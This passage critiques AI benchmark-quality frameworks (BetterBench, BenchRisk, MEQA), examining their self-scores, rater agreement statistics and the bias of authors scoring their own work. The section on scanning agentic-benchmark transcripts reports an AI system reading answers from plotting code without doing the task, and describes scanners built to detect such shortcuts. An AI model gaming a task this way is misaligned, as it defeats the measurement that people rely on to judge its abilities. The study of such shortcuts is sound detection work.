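The design score is then 150 ÷ 11, or 13.6, and the usability score is 245 ÷ 20, or 12.3. Both are still above 10, the authors' threshold for a reasonably good benchmark, and above the averages for the benchmarks they scored, which were 10.7 for design and 8.7 for usability. Even on a harsh reading, BetterBench is well documented by its own standards, but its perfect record depended on decisions the authors made about their own framework.

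Those decisions could also affect other people's benchmarks. Developers who want their benchmarks listed on the BetterBench website have to submit the same checklist, and Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept only benchmarks whose developers have completed some or all of it. A developer with no replication script could follow the published example and write "n/a".

The checklist is also shorter than the framework. Six of BetterBench's 46 criteria, all about documentation, do not appear among the checklist's 40 items. They cover permanent identifiers, standardised metadata, data preprocessing, the annotation process, the representativeness of the data, and standardised documentation. The framework probably grew. Reuel and colleagues count 40 best practices and 25 benchmarks in an abstract in the online proceedings of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published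 the paper. They describe rescoring benchmarks whenever they added or changed a criterion, but they seem not to have rescored BetterBench itself.

At least one of the six, the annotation criterion, would have been a useful test. Developers meet it by describing the people who labelled their data, the instructions those people followed, the quality checks, and how far the annotators agreed. BetterBench's ratings are also annotations. Reuel and colleagues publish detailed instructions and explain that at least two people rated each benchmark, but they give no measure of agreement in their account of the procedure. Under their guidelines, that would probably earn 10 points instead of 15.

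### What BetterBench's pass leaves open

BetterBench's pass isn't evidence of its own construct validity, because its criteria don't cover that. The closest criterion is whether developers describe how the capability they want to test translates into the tasks they set. A clear description can be wrong, so, contrary to the guidelines, it doesn't ensure that the tasks accurately reflect the capability. A developer who claimed that chess puzzles measure honesty, and explained the supposed connection for every puzzle, would receive 15 points.

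BetterBench gets a "yes" on this item because it explains each of its criteria. It defines a high-quality benchmark as one that is interpretable, clear about its purpose and scope, and usable, so leaving out construct validity is consistent with that definition. But someone choosing between two benchmarks will probably take "quality" to include measuring the right thing, and the checklist provides no evidence of whether a benchmark does.

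The correlation between the paper's design and usability scores provides little such evidence. Reuel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 across all the benchmarks, where 1 would be a perfect match. Agreement between two separate measures of quality would be some reason to trust both, but the same team produced both scores from the same documents, and both reward developers who write things down carefully. For the eight benchmarks that do not test foundation models, the correlation was 0.48 and not statistically significant.

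### BenchRisk's verdict on itself

McGregor and colleagues discuss BenchRisk's quality at the end of an appendix. They believe it "would score highly on all dimensions except for its correctness". They expect correctness to suffer from biases they introduced, chiefly because they built the list of failure modes one benchmark at a time.

This is an expectation, with no score for any failure mode. BenchRisk is not among the 26 benchmarks in the paper's table of results, and Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry also has 26 subjects. Readers can object to individual answers among BetterBench's 40, as above, but BenchRisk's verdict has none to examine. Unlike BetterBench's checklist, though, the verdict does include an admission of weakness.

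The admission is serious because a framework is correct when a higher score indicates a better benchmark. If BenchRisk is weak on that, its other strengths are of limited use, because readers would get clear and stable scores that may be wrong. McGregor and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks when they report each one's lowest score as well as its mean. By that standard, the exception they make for correctness is the most important part of their verdict on BenchRisk. They also say that intelligibility depends partly on correctness, since users can't properly understand biased results. They would therefore need to explain why a weakness in correctness would not also weaken BenchRisk's intelligibility.

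Scoring "highly" would also be unusual on this scale. None of the 26 benchmarks scored above 59 for comprehensiveness, and only AILuminate, at 75, and ARC-AGI-Private, at 52, scored above 28 for longevity. A score of 70 on both dimensions would put BenchRisk ahead of every benchmark for comprehensiveness and all but AILuminate for longevity.

### Would BenchRisk score highly on longevity?

Longevity is the easiest part of the verdict to test, because the paper describes both how the team runs BenchRisk and several of the practices that earn longevity points. The developers who might adapt to BenchRisk are those who make benchmarks.

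| Practice that BenchRisk rewards | What BenchRisk's own team does |
|---|---|
| Restrict evaluation on demand (mitigation 67) | Invites benchmark developers to score their own benchmarks |
| Keep the evaluator or the correct answers private (mitigation 28) | Publishes the failure modes, the mitigations and their effects on the score |
| Withhold the test set from developers (mitigation 145) | Publishes all the questions |

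On a literal reading, BenchRisk earns nothing for any of these practices. It is slightly unclear which score Mitigation 28 affects, because McGregor and colleagues place the failure mode it addresses under correctness in a worked example but, in their discussion, credit the practice for AILuminate's high longevity score. If it belongs to correctness, publishing the materials lowers the correctness score, which they already expect to be low.

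The closed version of ARC-AGI scored 52 for longevity and the public version scored 9, which suggests how much openness can lower the score. McGregor and colleagues say that every benchmark with a low longevity score could raise it substantially by becoming more confidential. BenchRisk is about as open as a project can be, so it would be surprising if a literal reading of the criteria gave it a high longevity score.

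A more practical reason for doubt is that many of BenchRisk's questions have an obvious right answer, such as whether the developers refrain from making the evaluator public, and McGregor and colleagues do not plan to ask for evidence. They argue that a research paper by a benchmark's authors is no stronger evidence than a direct statement from them, since both rest on the authors' word. That is partly fair, but outsiders have a better chance of catching a false claim when a paper describes the practice in detail. BenchRisk's specification lists faithful reporting by the organisation behind a benchmark as an assumption.

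BenchRisk's team is much less trusting of companies that build models, and says that BetterBench, unlike BenchRisk, does not presume an adversarial relationship with them. Yet benchmark developers can have commercial motives too. AILuminate's stated purpose includes helping businesses to deploy reliable systems, and a good reliability score could make it more attractive to them. McGregor and colleagues think their original scores are too low and expect benchmark developers' own scores to replace them over time. If those developers gave themselves the benefit of every doubt, scores would bunch together near the top and BenchRisk would become less useful for choosing between benchmarks, much as model benchmarks become less useful when every new model gets nearly full marks.

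Arguably, though, criteria about secrecy should not apply to a framework, because developers need the published list to improve their benchmarks. The limit on repeated runs makes even less sense for a framework. The developers of a benchmark can read BenchRisk's questions and points before they start, so scoring it a second time tells them almost nothing new. BenchRisk also depends on developers taking part, because outsiders often can't see how an organisation handles its private data. Openness may also help BenchRisk last, since anyone can propose a missing failure mode for the next version.

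This argument is convincing for a practice such as restricting evaluation on demand, where a truthful "yes" means that the benchmark is better protected. It is weaker for practices that developers can follow in name only. Mitigation 75, for example, is to carry out design studies with potential users, and a short conversation with two colleagues might be enough for a "yes". Reuel and colleagues foresaw this problem with their own framework, BetterBench. In their rules for using it, they ask developers not to game it, for instance by updating the date of the last code check without checking the code.

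The argument also doesn't solve the problem of false answers. McGregor and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Future versions of BenchRisk will display developers' own statements that they have adopted a practice and have not since undone it, for example by sharing test data with a paying partner. Developers may be more careful about a public statement with their name on it. Random checks would help more and would not require the team to hide anything. For now, BenchRisk deserves a high longevity score only if the team exempts it from the secrecy criteria and finds a way to deal with developers who exaggerate, but the verdict in the appendix mentions neither condition.

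### The other four parts of the verdict

Comprehensiveness is a very large task for BenchRisk, whose stated scope is to identify "all failure modes likely to lead a person to make a false inference" about a language model, along with mitigations for them. One of its failure modes is defining a task too broadly to cover it reasonably well, and 16 of the scored benchmarks had no mitigation for it. McGregor and colleagues advise developers in this position to state the limits of what they cover, and they have done so to some extent themselves by leaving problems specific to simulators for later. Only a search that does not rely on their list of 57 failure modes can show how much it leaves out.

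Intelligibility depends on how readers interpret the scores. AILuminate was the only benchmark to earn points for studying whether users understand how it presents its results, and the BenchRisk team's account of developing their framework does not mention a similar study. Another failure mode is presenting scores without any indication of uncertainty. McGregor and colleagues estimated the effect of rater error for one benchmark, BBQ, a test of social bias, but their main table gives all 26 benchmarks a single whole number on each dimension. This is a real fault that the team could find by applying BenchRisk to itself, and could repair. The repair would not show whether people who buy or regulate AI systems draw the right conclusions from the table, but the team could find out by showing it to some of them.

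For consistency, the main source of chance variation is the rater. Five of the authors reached only moderate agreement when they rated BBQ separately, which casts doubt on the expectation of a high score. They also knew the framework well, so the result may not carry over to first-time BenchRisk users, and ratings by outsiders would be better evidence.

The low expectation for correctness is more credible than the four favourable ones because the authors had little to gain from it, but it still needs checking. They attribute the problem mainly to the order in which they examined the benchmarks, but the scores could also be wrong because the experts misjudged how severe a failure is or how much a mitigation helps. A self-score would rest on the same estimates, but defects that other researchers have found in the scored benchmarks could reveal such errors, for example if benchmarks with high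 correctness scores had as many wrong answers in their keys as those with low scores.

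## Agreement between people who apply the same framework

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who apply the same criteria to the same benchmark give the same answers. Researchers can measure it without an answer key. If two raters disagree, either one of them is wrong or the criterion has no single right answer, and both are problems for the framework. Agreement is weaker evidence for the framework than disagreement is against it, because raters who misread a criterion in the same way also agree.

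### Five raters and one benchmark

After McGregor and colleagues had applied BenchRisk, five of them separately scored BBQ, the test of social bias, by deciding whether its developers had adopted each of the 196 mitigations. The five did not include the coauthor who had most often acted as second reviewer. All five agreed on 117 mitigations, four of the five agreed on 33, and they split three to two on 46. At least one rater therefore disagreed with the others on 40% of the list.

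The team summarises this with Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters that corrects for chance. The correction matters because two people who ignored the documents and answered "no" nine times out of ten would still agree on 82% of the questions. The formula is:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the raters' observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

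Readers can work out P from the published counts. Five raters form ten pairs. When all five agree, so do all ten pairs. A lone dissenter disagrees with four people, which leaves six pairs in agreement, a share of 0.6. In a three-to-two split, the majority contains three agreeing pairs and the minority one, a share of 0.4. The average is therefore:

P = (117 × 1 + 33 × 0.6 + 46 × 0.4) ÷ 196 = 0.79

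McGregor and colleagues report a kappa of 0.53, which implies that Pₑ was about 0.56. For yes-or-no questions, Pₑ is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all the answers will match, so a value of 0.56 means that about a third of the answers were of one kind and two thirds of the other. The raters agreed on 79% of comparisons, which is slightly more than halfway from the 56% expected by chance to 100%.

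McGregor and colleagues call this moderate agreement. *MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues, 2025), a framework for scoring question-and-answer benchmarks, treats a kappa below 0.4 as poor and one above 0.75 as excellent. BenchRisk's kappa falls between the two. Such cut-offs are conventions and don't establish how much agreement a user of the scores needs.

The BenchRisk team reviewed the disagreements and attributed most of them to reviewer error or to subjective assessments. The two call for different remedies, since a second look corrects an error but not a difference of opinion. The pattern of splits gives some idea of the mix. If every mitigation had a clear answer and each rater independently got 12% of them wrong, P would also be 0.79, but the splits would look different:

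| | Unanimous | One dissenter | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 105 | 70 | 21 |
| Actual | 117 | 33 | 46 |

The real raters had half as many lone dissenters and twice as many close splits, so much of the disagreement was concentrated on particular mitigations. Vague wording would produce this pattern, as would evidence in an appendix that any rater might miss. Either way, the BenchRisk team could probably gain more by revising those 46 mitigations than by asking raters to be more careful in general.

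The choice of benchmark probably raised the agreement, as did the raters' familiarity with the framework. BBQ was the third benchmark the team scored, and they clarified descriptions of failure modes and added mitigations to suit its methods. A test on one benchmark also can't show how much agreement varies between benchmarks.

### How much the scores move

Kappa gives every mitigation the same weight, but BenchRisk's formula does not. If a rater overlooks the restriction on unlimited runs, the benchmark's score drops by 0.56 points. If another mitigation had already cut the likelihood of that failure to 0.3, the same oversight would lower the score by only 0.17. A framework with a good kappa could therefore still produce scores that depend on a few disputed answers, and a mediocre kappa does not rule out fairly stable scores.

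McGregor and colleagues examined this by simulating raters. For example, if two of the five real raters had credited BBQ with a mitigation, a simulated rater did so with probability 0.4. They ran the simulation 100 times for each dimension, ranked the resulting scores, and reported the 5th, 50th and 95th. The range is an estimate of how much the score might vary if one person rated BBQ without a second reviewer. Published BenchRisk scores have a second reviewer, so in that respect they should vary less than the simulation suggests.

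In another respect the simulation may be too optimistic, because it draws each answer separately, which cancels out a rater's consistent tendency to be lenient or strict. If two raters said yes and three said no on each of the 46 close splits, simulated raters would credit BBQ with about 18 of these mitigations, and usually with between 13 and 24. But if the same two people said yes every time, a real rater would credit either all 46 or none. McGregor and colleagues do not report how lenient each rater was overall.

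This matters for the ranking because many benchmarks have similar scores. Thirteen of the 26 have mean scores between 40 and 51, and BBQ is one of four that share a mean of 49. Other raters could easily put those thirteen in a different order. They would be much less likely to rank AILuminate, at 74, below Wordcraft, a word-combination game for testing commonsense, at 13.

The team also tried a majority vote, in which BBQ received credit for a mitigation if at least three of the five raters said it was present. Voting removes most isolated errors. If each rater independently gets 12% of answers wrong, a majority of five is wrong only about 1.4% of the time. But voting doesn't correct a misreading that most of the raters share.

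To see whether the vote was an improvement, McGregor and colleagues compared it with the findings of a BBQ author, and it was generally closer to them. They do not name this author, presumably Alicia Parrish, who is BBQ's first author and the only author the two papers share. She also gave early advice on BenchRisk's failure modes and mitigations. Her knowledge of BBQ makes her a useful check on whether the raters got their facts right, but she is a weaker check on the framework because she may interpret its questions as the rest of the team does. She may also be biased in scoring her own benchmark.

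Her findings differed most from the raters' on intelligibility, which covers whether users can understand the results. The team concluded that the mitigations about communication need clearer criteria. That is plausible, since how clear an explanation is depends partly on the reader. The benchmark's author is not obviously the better judge of these questions, because people who designed a test already know what its scores mean and may not notice that the paper leaves this out.

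### Values that the raters did not judge

The kappa of 0.53 measures agreement only on whether BBQ had each mitigation, not on the severities or the mitigations' effects, which a committee had already fixed.

Raters can answer every question correctly, agree perfectly, and still produce the wrong ranking if the framework's severity values are wrong. In an invented example, a committee gives the failure "users misread the charts" a severity of 0.9 and "the answer key contains errors" a severity of 0.5. Benchmark A has a mitigation that makes misread charts 80% less likely, and benchmark B has one that makes answer-key errors 80% less likely. Five raters agree on all of this, so kappa is 1. A scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and B scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. But if misread charts rarely lead anyone to a bad decision, and their severity should have been 0.3, then A should have scored 0.24 and ranked below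 B.

The BenchRisk team could also measure agreement on these values by having several experts assign severities separately, before any discussion. Kappa suits categories, but severities are numbers on a scale, for which Raldua Veuthey and colleagues recommend the intraclass correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the things rated. A low correlation would be a reason to publish ranges instead of single severities. A high correlation would show that the experts agree, but not that they are right.

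### What a consensus hides

BetterBench reports no agreement coefficient. Reuel and colleagues state that they never needed a third reviewer, but this does not show how often the two reviewers initially agreed, because they could have differed on half the criteria and settled every case in conversation. Conversation can correct errors, but it can also let the more senior or more stubborn reviewer prevail, and the final score does not show which happened.

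They chose a scale with only four levels so that clear-cut criteria would make the scoring relatively objective. An agreement coefficient would have tested that claim. If the scale worked as intended, two people reading the same documents should usually have chosen the same level before discussing their scores. Disagreement is most likely at the boundary between partly and fully meeting a criterion.

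BetterBench's first round of scoring covered 46 criteria and 24 benchmarks, so it must have produced up to 1,104 pairs of independent scores, fewer once inapplicable criteria are excluded. If the team kept those scores, it could still calculate agreement without rating anything again. Because BetterBench's levels have an order, a weighted kappa would be suitable. The common quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so scores of 0 and 15, which are three steps apart, count nine times as much as scores of 0 and 5, which are one step apart.

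Reuel and colleagues publish each benchmark's individual scores with written justifications, so outsiders can do part of this testing themselves. They can rate a benchmark without looking at its published scores, then compare the two sets. This would show whether a newcomer who follows the guidelines arrives at the scores on the website, which is more useful to most readers than a measure of agreement within the team.

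### People and a language model in MEQA

Raldua Veuthey and colleagues divide MEQA into eight criteria and 44 sub-criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. They tried it on nine benchmarks of language models' cybersecurity knowledge, and the average scores ranged from 2.7 to 3.6.

Three people rated the benchmarks independently. They gave exactly the same score on more than 80% of the sub-criteria and never differed by more than one point. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, so although it looks better than BenchRisk's result, the two aren't directly comparable. Assuming 80% agreement between pairs of raters, kappa would be 0.75 if they used all five scores equally often (20% chance agreement) and 0.6 if almost all their scores were one of two values (about 50% chance agreement). The scores within each benchmark varied widely, which makes the higher value more likely, but the team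 could have calculated kappa to find out.

One of MEQA's sub-criteria gives benchmarks credit for reporting agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa (for two raters), Fleiss' kappa or an intraclass correlation. MEQA's account of its own raters does not meet that standard, so in this case applying the framework to itself reveals a real gap, which the team could easily fill.

The team also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rate the same benchmarks. They report that its scores tended to match the human ones, especially at the extremes of 1 and 5, but give no figure for the agreement. Another of their sub-criteria is that developers who use a model as a rater should calculate how often it agrees with experts.

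The match is also less impressive than it sounds, because each prompt gave GPT-4o the sub-criterion, an explanation of how well the benchmark met it, and examples that people had already scored. The hard part of rating a benchmark is finding and judging the evidence, and most of that was already in the explanation. GPT-4o had to turn a verbal assessment into a number, with human scores to imitate. Raldua Veuthey and colleagues found that it still sometimes gave wrong scores. It gave higher marks when authors wrote about their work in a positive tone, and occasionally scored a sub-criterion that did not apply.

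### Machine raters for agentic benchmarks

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding study of machine raters. An agentic benchmark gives an AI system a task that requires many steps and tools, such as fixing a bug in a program. Each attempt produces a transcript, which can be far too long for a person to check.

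Mohl and colleagues began with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. It has 10 criteria for task validity (a system can succeed only by having the ability under test), 20 for outcome validity (the scoring recognises success correctly) and 13 for reporting. Many of these can't be judged from a transcript. Mohl and colleagues adapted some of those that can into four scanners, which are prompts that tell a language model to look for a particular fault:

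- Ground truth access: the system could find the answer without doing the task.
- Answer format ambiguity: a correct solution could fail because the instructions were unclear.
- Guessing: the system could succeed by choosing among a few likely answers.
- Tool failure: the system failed because something in the test environment was broken.

People and scanners graded transcripts from 0, for no evidence of a fault, to 3, for a fault that affects whether the system passes. Five people made 770 gradings for a development set, which the team used to improve the prompts. The team then froze the scanners and compared them with 742 human gradings on a separate test set. The scanners ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the quadratic-weighted kappa between each scanner and the human graders.

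| Scanner | GPT-5.4, development | GPT-5.4, test | Sonnet 4.6, development | Sonnet 4.6, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Answer format ambiguity | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Tool failure | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Agreement between machine raters and people on the test set ranged from 0.15 to 0.75. It was lowest for tool failure, probably because commands often fail in these transcripts and a rater has to know which failures the benchmark's designers intended. In CORE-Bench, for example, systems have to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and installing missing software is part of the task. The GPT-5.4 scanner often reported the missing software as a fault, while Sonnet 4.6 treated it as intended.

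In seven of the eight comparisons, the scanners agreed more with people on the test set than on the development set, although scanners normally do better on the examples used to improve them. One possible reason is that only the test set's human graders could see the scanners' output. A grader who is unsure between 1 and 2 may choose 2 after seeing a scanner's score of 2 and its explanation. The table doesn't prove that the graders were influenced, because the sets also contained different benchmarks and the team deliberately picked more flagged transcripts for the test set. Still, because the graders could see the scanners' output, the test figures are not a clean measure of independent agreement.

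A scanner with a high kappa can also miss most faults. GPT-5.4's scanner for answer format ambiguity reached a kappa of 0.74, but Mohl and colleagues estimate that it caught only 25% of the transcripts with a clear fault. It caught 14 of the 20 that people found in the transcripts they checked. The estimate for the whole test set is much lower because people checked only a small share of the transcripts the scanner had not flagged, so each fault they found there stands for many more in unchecked transcripts. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 faults, and its margin of error runs from 13% to 51%.

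Mohl and colleagues don't report a coefficient for how well the human graders agreed with one another, which is the most important missing number. The graders settled ambiguous cases together, and Mohl and colleagues say that reasonable disagreements were common. Without a coefficient for the graders, a scanner's coefficient of 0.40 is hard to interpret. The scanner is about as good as another person if two people would also reach only 0.40, but much worse if they would reach 0.90.

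The team did compare scanners with each other. On tool failure, the two models were given the same prompt but agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. In a less rigorous check on the ground truth scanner, GPT-5.4 agreed with its own earlier run at 0.74. Repeated runs of one model would therefore have made its ratings look fairly dependable, but comparing two models showed that they interpreted the task differently. In conversations from Tau2-bench, a customer-service test, GPT-5.4 counted details from the simulated customer as leaked answers, and Sonnet 4.6 did not.

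Some of the scanners' findings don't depend on agreement, because a reader can check them. In one CORE-Bench task, the system had to run three programs and report the labels on a graph. It read the labels in the plotting code instead. The scanner pointed to the lines where the labels appeared, and anyone can open the file and check.

Other faults leave no such trace. While developing the scanners, Mohl and colleagues planted correct solutions where the system under test could reach them. The system often did the task without using them, so the transcript rarely showed that a solution had been available. Two raters who read only such a transcript would agree that the benchmark had no fault, even though it did.

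## Scores given by authors to their own work

Raters can also disagree because one of them made the benchmark. BenchRisk's results table allows a small test of how much this matters. McGregor and colleagues mark three of the 26 benchmarks in the table as sharing an author with BenchRisk. They also report that benchmark authors scored three benchmarks, apparently the same three, and that BenchRisk authors then confirmed those scores. The team scored the other 23 from public documents.

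### Three benchmarks that share an author with BenchRisk

BenchRisk shares authors with three of the benchmarks it scores. AILuminate has a mean score of 74, BBQ has 49, and MLCommons 0.5, AILuminate's predecessor, has 41. Only one BenchRisk author worked on BBQ, while five worked on MLCommons 0.5. At least four, including Sean McGregor, co-wrote *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0 of that benchmark.

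The three benchmarks average 54.7, and the other 23 average 38.1. Of the 2,600 ways to pick three benchmarks from the 26, 58 (2.2%) give an average of at least 54.7. The gap is therefore larger than chance would usually produce.

AILuminate accounts for most of this result. All 58 of those triples include AILuminate, because the three best benchmarks without it average only 53.7. The other two, BBQ and MLCommons 0.5, average an unremarkable 45. Of the 300 possible pairs from the 25 benchmarks other than AILuminate, 58 (19%) do at least as well.

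So the main question is why AILuminate scored 74. Favouritism would explain the score, but so would the work AILuminate's developers did on the problems that BenchRisk's list began with. Many of its points also come from practices that give a rater little room to be generous, such as keeping the evaluator private. These practices especially raise its longevity score, but AILuminate would still lead without that dimension, because it averages 74 on the other four and the next highest, WinoGrande, averages 63.

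The points for test questions written by language models are also evidence against favouritism. McGregor and colleagues worry that such questions may give some models an unfair advantage, and they list eight possible mitigations. They rate having the benchmark's creators write every prompt themselves as the most effective. BBQ's creators did this, but AILuminate's developers deliberately used language models, so AILuminate cannot earn those points.

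The team also scored MLCommons 0.5, the benchmark that inspired BenchRisk, only one point above the average of 40 for all 26 benchmarks. This is weaker evidence of impartiality than it seems, because AILuminate had already replaced version 0.5. A low score therefore did its makers little harm, and it makes their later progress look larger.

BetterBench seems to have less of a problem with shared authors. McGregor and colleagues took many of the benchmarks they scored from BetterBench's selection, and none of BetterBench's six authors appears in the benchmark author lists that they print in full. This check is incomplete because they shorten the lists for large collaborations such as BIG-bench, and because BetterBench scored some benchmarks that BenchRisk did not.

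### Order effects

MLCommons 0.5, AILuminate and BBQ were also the first three benchmarks that the BenchRisk team processed, in that order. The team then processed the public and private versions of ARC-AGI, followed by TruthfulQA, AIRBench and GPQA. By then new benchmarks were adding far fewer items to the list, so the team processed the remaining 18 in parallel. The table shows the average score for each group.

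| | Author shared with BenchRisk | No shared author |
|---|---|---|
| First eight benchmarks | 54.7 (3 benchmarks) | 45.0 (5 benchmarks) |
| Remaining 18 | none | 36.2 (18 benchmarks) |

No benchmark with a shared author came late, so these scores don't show how much of the 54.7 reflects authorship and how much reflects order. Without AILuminate, the benchmarks with a shared author (BBQ and MLCommons 0.5) average 45.0, the same as the other early benchmarks.

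Early benchmarks without a shared author also scored higher than late ones, as they would if the order of scoring affected the results. But there are only five of these early benchmarks, and the closed version of ARC-AGI scored 61, while the other four average 41. The team also did not randomize the order, so the early benchmarks may simply be better.

McGregor and colleagues expect the order of scoring to have affected the scores in three ways, not all of which favour the early benchmarks. First, they spent more time looking for failure modes in the early benchmarks, so the list contains too many of those benchmarks' problems. They believe this favours the early benchmarks. It should when the developers fixed the problems, because BenchRisk awards points for fixes, but adding an unfixed problem to the list lowers the benchmark's score. Too many MLCommons problems on the list would therefore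 help AILuminate, whose developers worked on those problems, more than version 0.5. This is consistent with AILuminate's score of 74 and version 0.5's score of 41.

The list also favours early benchmarks because it covers their good practices more fully. For example, the team added mitigations to suit BBQ. A late benchmark gets no credit for an equally good protection that isn't on the list.

The remaining effect works against them. Late benchmarks can have failure modes that early ones could not, and the team is likely to have missed some of these. Suppose the list contains ten equally severe failure modes. An early benchmark that uses only text fully mitigates six and scores 60, while a late one that uses images mitigates five and scores 50. The late benchmark also has four unmitigated failure modes that arise only with images and are not on the list. Adding them would reduce its score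 to 5 out of 14, or 36. The text-only benchmark could get credit for failure modes it cannot have, as WinoGrande did for its simple evaluator, which would raise its score to 10 out of 14, or 71. Leaving out the image failure modes therefore shrinks the early benchmark's lead from about 35 points to 10.

McGregor and colleagues do not estimate the size of any of these effects, so their net direction is unknown. A second team could find out by building its own list from a different starting set and scoring the same 26 benchmarks with it. If AILuminate still came first by a wide margin, its place in the order would not explain its score. An easier check would be to recalculate the existing table using only items that the original team added after the first three benchmarks.

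### Whether developers should score their own benchmarks

Most of BenchRisk's scores come from outsiders, but McGregor and colleagues want benchmark developers to take over the scoring. They expect self-scores to contain fewer of the errors and subjective disagreements found in the five-rater test, because developers have inside knowledge of their work.

That is convincing for errors, but much less so for subjective assessments. Developers who decide whether their own results page is clear enough are still judging their own work.

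Self-scoring should also give developers credit for practices missing from their public documents, but it could easily give them too much. BenchRisk will not require evidence, and many of the questions about its 196 mitigations are open to generous interpretation. Suppose two developers let anyone request an evaluation but take a week to process each request. Mitigation 67 asks whether they restrict or avoid evaluation on demand. One developer considers the delay a restriction and answers yes, which adds 0.56 points, while the other answers no because anyone can make a request, and gets nothing. Both have answered honestly, but the developer who interpreted the question more generously gets the higher score.

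Voluntary self-scoring also affects comparisons between benchmarks. Developers who expect to gain points have the strongest reason to take part, and an organisation with paid staff can fill in the form more easily than academics who moved on from their benchmark years ago. Scores for maintained, commercially useful benchmarks would rise, while older academic benchmarks would keep the low scores that outsiders gave them. Part of the gap would reflect a real difference in quality, since maintenance matters, but part would come from who had filled in the form. The current table already mixes the two kinds of score, although readers can at least see this from the asterisks.

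There is little sign so far that self-scores have replaced the original ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's copy of the data still contained 26 benchmarks in June 2026. It identifies them only by codes, but its seven items appear to be the five dimensions plus the mean and the minimum. Averaging those seven figures from the 2025 paper gives 70.7 for AILuminate, close to the 70.6 of the top entry in Stanford's list. The other entries also match the paper to within about a point. This copy shows no sign of the general rise that self-scoring should produce, though BenchRisk's own website may hold newer scores.

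### Authors who rate their own medical reviews

Medical researchers have studied shared authorship in larger samples. A systematic review gathers and assesses the studies on a medical question, and an overview does the same with systematic reviews. Overview authors rate the quality of each review with a checklist, much as BenchRisk rates benchmarks. They have often written some of those reviews themselves.

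In *Quality ratings of reviews in overviews* (2018), Pieper, Waltering and colleagues examined 98 overviews. Twenty came from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews. Of these, 18 included at least one review that shared an author with the overview, as did 40 of the other 78. The researchers could compare scores in 14 overviews that contained at least two reviews with a shared author and two without. In 11 of the 14, the reviews with a shared author had the higher average score.

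Because the overviews used different checklists, Pieper and colleagues divided each gap by the standard deviation of the scores. The result was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.90). When they excluded six overviews with heavily skewed scores, it fell to 0.34, and the interval just reached zero. On the same measure, the gap in BenchRisk's table is about 1.5, or 0.7 without AILuminate. Three benchmarks are far too few for a precise estimate, but the medical results suggest that some gap is common when authors score their own work.

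The gap varied with the checklist. The AMSTAR checklist has 11 items, and overview authors usually count how many a review meets. Reviews with a shared author scored about one point higher on it, but the data were also consistent with no difference. Another checklist ends with an overall grade from 1 to 7, and the gap in that grade was 1.9 points. Pieper and colleagues think an overall grade may leave more room for subjective judgement. That would be encouraging for BetterBench and BenchRisk, since both ask many separate questions. However, the same two researchers co-wrote all five overviews behind the 1.9-point gap, so it may reflect their work more than the checklist.

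None of this proves that the authors favoured themselves. Pieper and colleagues did not have enough cases to test whether the gap disappears when someone else does the rating. They also suggest that reviews with a shared author may score higher because more of them are recent or come from Cochrane, since reviews have improved over time and Cochrane's tend to be better than others. Researchers who know a checklist well may also report exactly what it asks for, which raises the score without improving the review. Benchmark developers who know BenchRisk's list could do the same, and BetterBench has the same weakness because so much of its score depends on documentation.

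### When authors score lower than outsiders

Lo, Mertz and Loeb (2014), in *Newcastle-Ottawa Scale*, found a gap in the opposite direction. The scale gives an observational study up to nine points for how well its design protects against bias. Reviewers had already used it to score influenza studies from the published articles. Lo and colleagues expected those scores to be too low because articles leave out details, so they surveyed the studies' authors about their methods and turned the answers into points. They received completed surveys for 65 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, or 36% of those eligible.

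The median score was 5 from the authors' answers and 6 from the reviewers'. The totals differed by at least two points in 30 of the 65 studies, and the reviewers' score was higher in 27 of those. Agreement on the total score was no better than chance, with a kappa of about zero.

Most of the one-point gap between the reviewers' and authors' average totals comes from a single item, on how the researchers established who had been exposed to the factor under study. Reviewers credited 59 studies with using secure records, which earn a point. But 44 authors said they had used medical records, and the survey awarded no point for that answer. Reviewers' and authors' scores on this item differed in 53 of the 65 studies, which accounts for at least 0.6 points of the gap. The two groups may often have been describing the same records in different words, so the authors' lower scores don't necessarily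 mean that they were more honest or stricter than the reviewers.

Some of the remaining gap may reflect the authors' inside knowledge, which can lower a score as well as raise it. For example, a reviewer might assume from an article that the patients were typical of the population, while the authors knew that they were not.

In clinical trials, information from authors seems more often to raise the score. Lo and colleagues cite an earlier study of 98 randomised trials in which 55% of the articles failed to report allocation concealment. This safeguard prevents researchers from knowing, when they enrol a patient, which treatment the patient will receive. The investigators contacted the trials' authors and found that many had used safeguards their articles did not mention. Lo and colleagues suggest that the scoring rules explain the difference between the two kinds of study. In trials, missing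 information automatically counts against the study, whereas the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale lets the reviewer decide what probably happened.

BenchRisk is closer to the rule for trials, because its outside raters gave credit only for practices they could find in public documents. This supports McGregor and colleagues' view that the current scores are too low, but it doesn't justify collecting self-scores without evidence. The influenza researchers were describing their methods in a survey and had little to gain from a high score, while a BenchRisk score is public and could help a benchmark attract users.

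BenchRisk could make better use of what developers know by following the survey, in which Lo and colleagues asked authors what they had done and then awarded the points themselves. Developers could report how an outsider obtains an evaluation, how long it takes and how often one company can repeat it, and someone else could decide whether this counts as a restriction. Developers could still give false answers, but they would no longer decide how generously to interpret the question. The trouble over medical records shows that whoever awards the points also needs precise rules, or the scores will depend on vocabulary.

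### Recusal, evidence and blind rating

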